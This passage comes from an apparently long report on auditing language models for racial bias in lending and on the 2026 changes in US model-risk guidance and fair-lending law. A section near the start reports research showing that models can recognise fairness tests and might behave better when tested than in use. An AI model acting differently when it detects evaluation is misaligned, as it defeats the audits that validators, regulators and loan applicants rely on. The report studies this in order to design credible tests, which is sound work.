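Other small differences between two versions can look like bias. In Basu and Chakraborty's finance cases, changing the credentials of a source, such as replacing a leading bank's analyst with an amateur's blog, changed 23% of investment recommendations. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that models that retrieve job applications can react as strongly to changes unrelated to identity as to changes of race or gender. Without a control edit, meaning a change unrelated to identity, a validator could mistake this general sensitivity for discrimination.

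### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a fairness test than in use if it can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best. The study did not measure whether models recognise tests without being asked, or whether they behave differently when they do.

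Lukk's results are consistent with such an effect. Models divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the claimants' appeals differed only in the name, the median model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also told different stories, which disguised the test, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap across models rose from $36 to $121. Part of that rise may be chance, because the average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so random differences don't cancel out.

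Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment suggests that models may produce equal splits because the applications are otherwise identical, which is the right answer whether or not the model identifies the request as a test. Their models gave tied ranks to four copies of a file under names of different races, but also to four copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers couldn't tell whether the ties came from the identical files or from the models recognising a test, because when asked the purpose of the request, the models described 89% of both kinds of group as fairness or bias tests.

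The way researchers ask models whether they recognize a fairness test also affects the answer. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised groups and 74% of the groups with no racial contrast. When they described the purpose in their own words, they identified a fairness test in only 2% of the disguised groups and none of the single files. A lender that sends the two versions of an application in separate requests therefore has less reason to worry about recognition than one that shows them side by side.

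### Why one audit found large gaps and another found none

In November 2026, Agarwal and colleagues found gaps in denial rates that are too consistent to be explained by false alarms. With the basic prompt, 41 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group had a significant gap after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and only about two of those 41 should be false alarms. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result can also be correct, because the two teams tested very different things.

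| | Agarwal and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Neighbourhood's minority share, stated as a percentage | Applicant's name |
| Files | 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had denied | 12 invented files in each field |
| Models | Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Five much newer models |

How a test indicates race probably explains a good part of the difference in results. In the mortgage experiment by Bowen and colleagues, the approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3 when the test used a name instead of stating the applicant's race, with the same model and loans.

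The choice of files may also affect the result. In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring decisions, the interval for the racial gap was less than one point wide, which implies that changing the name almost never changed a decision. We would expect this if few of the 12 files were close calls. The denied applications that Agarwal and colleagues used probably included more close calls.

The age and size of the models can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B denied applications from minority neighbourhoods 12 points more often on average, but it also had the strongest preference for Black-associated names in the hiring study by Gao and colleagues. The same model can therefore favour a group on one task and disadvantage it on another.

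To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give current models the denied applications twice, once with the neighbourhood's minority share and once with only a name or street address as the signal. If the gap disappeared both times, the likely reason would be the newer models. If it disappeared only with the name or address, the likely reason would be the type of signal.

### Requirements for a credible test

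These findings point to six requirements for a validator who wants to rely on a bias test:

1. **Test the system as the lender will use it.** This includes the prompt, documents, output format and settings. In Young and Matthews's study, the share of responses that gave the same reference patient a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched on extended reasoning in two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.
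2. **Use several identity signals.** Ask the model in a separate session what it infers from each. If it can't identify the group from a name, a null result on names gives little information about dialect or address.
3. **Balance the files and their order.** Every group should appear with the same files and, in rankings, equally often in each position. Check this again for every subset.
4. **Plant disparities.** Change a known number of decisions in a copy of the results to test the analysis. Then lower the income in one version of some files to check that the model responds to a difference that should matter. The planted disparity should be about as small as the smallest gap the lender cares about.
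5. **Fix the main comparison, the correction and the margin in advance.** The margin should reflect harm to applicants, such as one percentage point in approvals, and not just the size of an effect in an earlier paper. Report the detection floor and the interval even if nothing is significant.
6. **Repeat the test after every update.** In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models went from favouring white-associated names by 2.1 points to favouring Black-associated names by 0.6 points, and then to no measurable gap. A lender should reuse the same files for each repeat, but also add new ones in case the old ones have entered the training data.

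## What supervisors and lending law require

A lender that uses a language model must know whether the model is reliable enough for the job, and it must not discriminate against applicants. Bank supervisors enforce the first duty, mostly through guidance and examinations. The second comes from statutes, which also bind lenders that no bank supervisor examines, and rejected applicants can often sue under them.

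A model can satisfy one duty and fail the other. A model that predicts default accurately but gives women higher interest rates than men with the same risk may be sound but illegal. A model that misreads one in five bank statements, regardless of who sent them, is unsound but treats applicants alike. In the United States, the rules on both duties changed in 2026.

### The model risk guidance of 2011 and 2026

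For 15 years, the main US guidance on sound models was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. It asked for "effective challenge", meaning that competent people, independent of the developers and influential enough to force changes, should question a model's assumptions and limits. Validators were to assess a model's conceptual soundness, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened.

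On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that document. The new guidance covers much the same subjects, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance does not apply to generative AI or AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and no bank will face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models, whose appendix had covered legal compliance as well as soundness.

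Under the new boundary, the guidance can cover one part of a lending system and exclude another. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's income from business accounts, and a scorecard uses that income to estimate the probability of default. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the language model. The scorecard's validator still has to check whether the scorecard's inputs are correct, so the language model's error rate matters. If the language model instead drafts a credit memo for an officer to read, the guidance might cover no part of the system.

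The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers now have to settle many questions about AI themselves. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. Meanwhile, validators can keep using the 2011 methods, but these are now voluntary good practice, and an examiner can't fault a bank simply for departing from the guidance.

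### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent presidential order. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it covers credit decisions among other uses and has six parts: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

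The OCC includes representativeness in its discussion of control, listing it with quality, origin, access and retention among the things that a bank's data governance "may address". It adds that a bank may consider the data a system receives and creates, including prompts, outputs, embeddings and synthetic examples. This could include a retrieval corpus or a fine-tuning set made from old credit memos. The bank still has to decide which population its data should represent.

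The OCC says the appropriate range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. That would support the separate alarms for small groups described earlier.

The OCC also suggests that a bank may classify each use by its potential consequences, how much authority the system has and how much human oversight it gets, rather than by how advanced the technology is. This approach is sensible for comparing a system that approves loans with one that sorts emails. But it could understate the risk of a tool that drafts memos, because human sign-off is a weak safeguard against omissions.

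None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. A validator can still read it as a list of questions an examiner might ask.

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework in late November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three main objections:

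- The OCC does not address the risk that a model will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason.
- It omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks.
- It is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

NJTODAY.NEWS based its report on Better Markets' statement and included no reply from the OCC. Morrison Foerster's summary supports the charge of inconsistency. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, but also says boards and senior managers "may establish" one.

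The objection about boards is partly right. The framework gives them a role, but it describes what they may do rather than what they are responsible for. The objection about unexplained rejections is stronger as a criticism of supervision than as a legal point. Another rule already requires lenders to give reasons, but examiners without specific criteria may not check whether those reasons are true.

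### The end of the effects test

The main US law against discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers consumer and business credit. It originally prohibited discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of certain consumer rights.

Regulation B sets out the detailed rules under the Act. From 1977 it included an "effects test", which applied the disparate impact standard to lending. A lender could defend a practice that harmed a protected group by showing that the practice met a legitimate business need and that no less harmful alternative would meet that need as well.

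The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The rule also restricts lending programmes reserved for disadvantaged groups and narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The agency explains its reasons in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

The CFPB's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the wording that was central to the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to allow disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Court stressed this phrase because it describes a result rather than a motive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act simply forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of race and other protected characteristics.

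The CFPB also argues that the effects test could defeat the Act's purpose. A lender afraid of liability might consider race when designing its policies, or drop a policy that would expand credit overall because of its effect on one group. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The table lists the opponents' main legal arguments and the agency's replies.

| Opponents' argument | CFPB's reply |
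|---|---|
| The Act uses the words "on the basis of", which the Supreme Court used in 1971 when it recognised disparate impact in employment law | The Court used that phrase interchangeably with "because of", and neither refers to effects |
| The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans has no wording about effects either, but the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it | That section has an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless without such claims, and the lending Act has nothing similar |
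| Punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, so some violations must be unintentional | Intent has degrees, and reckless disregard for the law is one of them |
| A Senate report from 1976 said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices | A committee report cannot make up for missing words in the Act |
| Agencies and courts accepted such claims for decades | The agencies that wrote the rules relied only on committee reports, and the appeals courts that agreed did not analyse the wording |

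The home-loan argument is probably the opponents' best, because the two sections use similar language about similar transactions. The CFPB's reply is reasonable, but the agency concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption long after it passed the original section. The exemption is therefore better evidence of what later legislators assumed than of what the original words meant. The CFPB's strongest point is that the lending Act contains no wording about effects.

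Opponents also objected that intent is hard to prove when a complex model, such as a language model, makes or shapes the decision, because no employee may have wanted the result or even known about it. The CFPB and its supporters answer that the Act still forbids intentional discrimination, including through proxies. That answer doesn't address cases where a developer's quality filter or a bank's old memos accidentally made the model worse for one group.

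### The lawsuits

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. Under its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so neither the old regulation nor the new one settles the question.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) filed one in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. In its complaint, NFHA (2026) argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, regulators and courts. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the plaintiffs also attack the CFPB's cost-benefit analysis, the 32-day comment period and the authority of its acting director. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues.

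The civil rights organisation National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the other suit in Massachusetts on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), says that they challenge all three changes to the regulation. NCLC represents them, so it is not a neutral source on the merits.

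A lender that stops checking for disparate impact could still be sued over its current decisions after the present rule changes. Applicants generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so someone refused in December 2026 could sue in late 2031. The Act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but it doesn't protect them from claims under other laws.

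### What lenders still may not do

*Disparate treatment* remains illegal under the Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, another law firm's summary, notes that this includes using neutral criteria as proxies to intentionally favour or harm a protected group. For example, a lender that scored applicants by neighbourhood to avoid Black borrowers would break the law.

It is less clear how this applies to a language model that treats names or neighbourhoods differently without anyone intending it. A lender could argue that it had no discriminatory purpose, and an applicant could reply that the lender used a system whose decisions depended on race, whatever its managers intended. The lender's position becomes much harder to defend if the lender keeps using the model after a validator reports the problem.

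*The duty to give reasons for denial* also remains in force. Regulation B requires specific reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered, although larger business applicants may have to request them. In the audit by Agarwal and colleagues, models cited "credit history" when none had been provided and often gave "other" as a reason. A lender that copied those reasons into its letters would probably violate this rule, even if it treated every group equally. A lender also can't safely rely on explanations the model generates afterwards, since Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral justifications for decisions that depended on race or sex.

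The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. In January 2026 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its regulation on such claims. Repeal would remove the department's detailed standards, but it could not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Act allows these claims. Under that ruling, a plaintiff who shows a gap in approval rates must also identify a policy that caused it.

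Validators can supply that kind of evidence, or help a lender rebut it. For example, relying on software that misreads photographed bank statements is a specific policy with a measurable effect, and better software is a less harmful alternative.

State law matters most for credit cards, car loans and business loans, which the Fair Housing Act usually does not cover. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has credit discrimination statutes, and those of California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are especially strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. In September, 14 state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to NFHA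 (2026).

Federal agencies are pulling back from disparate-impact enforcement. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August. Cooley adds that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency removed the concept from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations. For now, a lender is therefore more likely to face a disparate-impact claim from a state or a private plaintiff than from a federal agency.

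### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company that used algorithms to assess applicants. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary decisions by its own staff. One input was the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general also alleged that some denial letters gave inaccurate reasons.

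These allegations closely match problems that can arise with language models. A model fine-tuned on old memos also learns from discretionary decisions, and a college can carry information about race, as it did in Cook and Kazinnik's experiment. In this case, failure to test counts as a fault in itself.

The Earnest settlement is a weak precedent. No court ruled on the allegations, and the attorney general relied on federal lending law as well as state consumer-protection law. A similar case today would have to rest more heavily on state law. The Earnest case also concerned underwriting algorithms rather than a language model that drafts text for a credit officer.

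### Which test serves which duty

No statute or guidance discussed here prescribes a particular test for language models. The following table lists the main kinds of test and the duties each provides evidence for.

| Test | Duty it mainly serves | Where the duty comes from in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a random or stratified sample of outputs | Soundness | Banks' own policies, with the OCC framework as a guide to examiners' questions |
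| Comparing error rates between groups | Soundness and avoiding disparate impact | As above, plus the Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Changing only the applicant's identity | Avoiding disparate treatment | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Fair Housing Act and state laws |
| Comparing approvals and prices between groups | Avoiding disparate impact | Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Searching for a less discriminatory alternative | Avoiding disparate impact | Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
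| Comparing stated reasons with the facts in the file | Giving accurate reasons for denial | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B |

The 2026 rule makes identity swaps relatively more important because they come closest to testing for what the federal lending Act still forbids. But a lender that stopped comparing outcomes would also lose evidence about soundness, and refusing good applicants costs the lender money whether or not it is legal.

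Outcome comparisons can also help reveal disparate treatment. One industry commenter told the CFPB that some aspects of a disparate-impact claim could be evidence that a lender had adopted a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason. Other commenters wanted the agency to state that statistical imbalances alone can't prove disparate treatment.

### Does testing with race data create legal risk?

The legal risk of testing for bias depends on how the lender uses the data. Identity swaps carry the least risk because the validator invents the identities and needs no information about any customer's race. Measuring past outcomes by group carries somewhat more risk because it requires recorded or estimated race, but it does not change how the lender treats anyone.

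Using race to change decisions carries the most legal risk. A lender that adds race to a model, or sets a lower cutoff for one group to equalise approval rates, commits disparate treatment. Choosing among finished models partly by their racial disparity carries an intermediate risk. The lender applies the same model to every applicant, but race influenced which model it chose. The CFPB says disparate-impact liability may encourage this kind of behaviour.

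Lenders are uncertain about the boundary. While the CFPB was preparing the rule, several industry commenters asked it to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. They pointed out that other federal and state laws would continue to require attention to disparate impact.

Regulation B lets a lender keep the results of a "self-test" from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any likely violation. The lender may also ask applicants about race for the test. The protection covers only tests that create information the lender could not get from its loan files, so a customer survey can qualify but a statistical comparison of past approvals does not. A lender could argue that identity swaps qualify because they produce new information, but it should get legal advice before relying on that.

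Not testing has risks too, as Earnest's experience shows. The safest course is to limit who can see race data, use it to measure disparities, and correct the cause in a way that applies to everyone, such as replacing a poor document reader. A lender that finds a disparity and does nothing is in the worst position, because its own report may become evidence against it.

### Mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

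Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. Lenders that sell to them, including many that are not banks, are bound by contract to meet their requirements. Both companies make these lenders promise that the loans comply with the law, and a lender that breaks this promise may have to buy the loan back.

Freddie Mac added requirements for AI that took effect in March 2026, and Fannie Mae has since set its own. Freddie Mac requires lenders to have written policies for identifying, measuring and managing the risks of AI, to monitor their systems and to assign responsibility for them. Since the federal model risk guidance leaves out generative AI, these contractual requirements may be the more concrete obligation for a mortgage lender that uses a language model. They cover governance but do not specify how many files a validator should check or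 how large a disparity is acceptable.

### The European Union, Britain and Singapore

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data directly. It classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The data used to train and test high-risk systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination.

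The EU AI Act ties representativeness to the system's purpose and the people on whom it will be used, whereas US guidance leaves open whom the data should represent. For a lender in Portugal, those people are Portuguese applicants, including groups that the web covers poorly. The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only if other data would not be enough. Its high-risk category for credit covers only the creditworthiness of individuals, so it excludes loans to companies.

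These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so lenders need to check which date applies before making plans.

Britain relies on general rules. The Bank of England's model risk principles, in force since May 2024, apply to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and cover AI models along with others. The Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A lender can defend a policy that puts a protected group at a disadvantage only if the policy is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Lenders therefore have a legal reason to compare outcomes between groups and look for less harmful alternatives.

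Singapore's financial regulator published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. It asks firms to justify any decision that systematically disadvantages a group, and to review data and models for unintentional bias. In November 2025 it proposed broader guidelines on AI risk that explicitly include generative AI and AI agents. US agencies left both out of their model risk guidance five months later.
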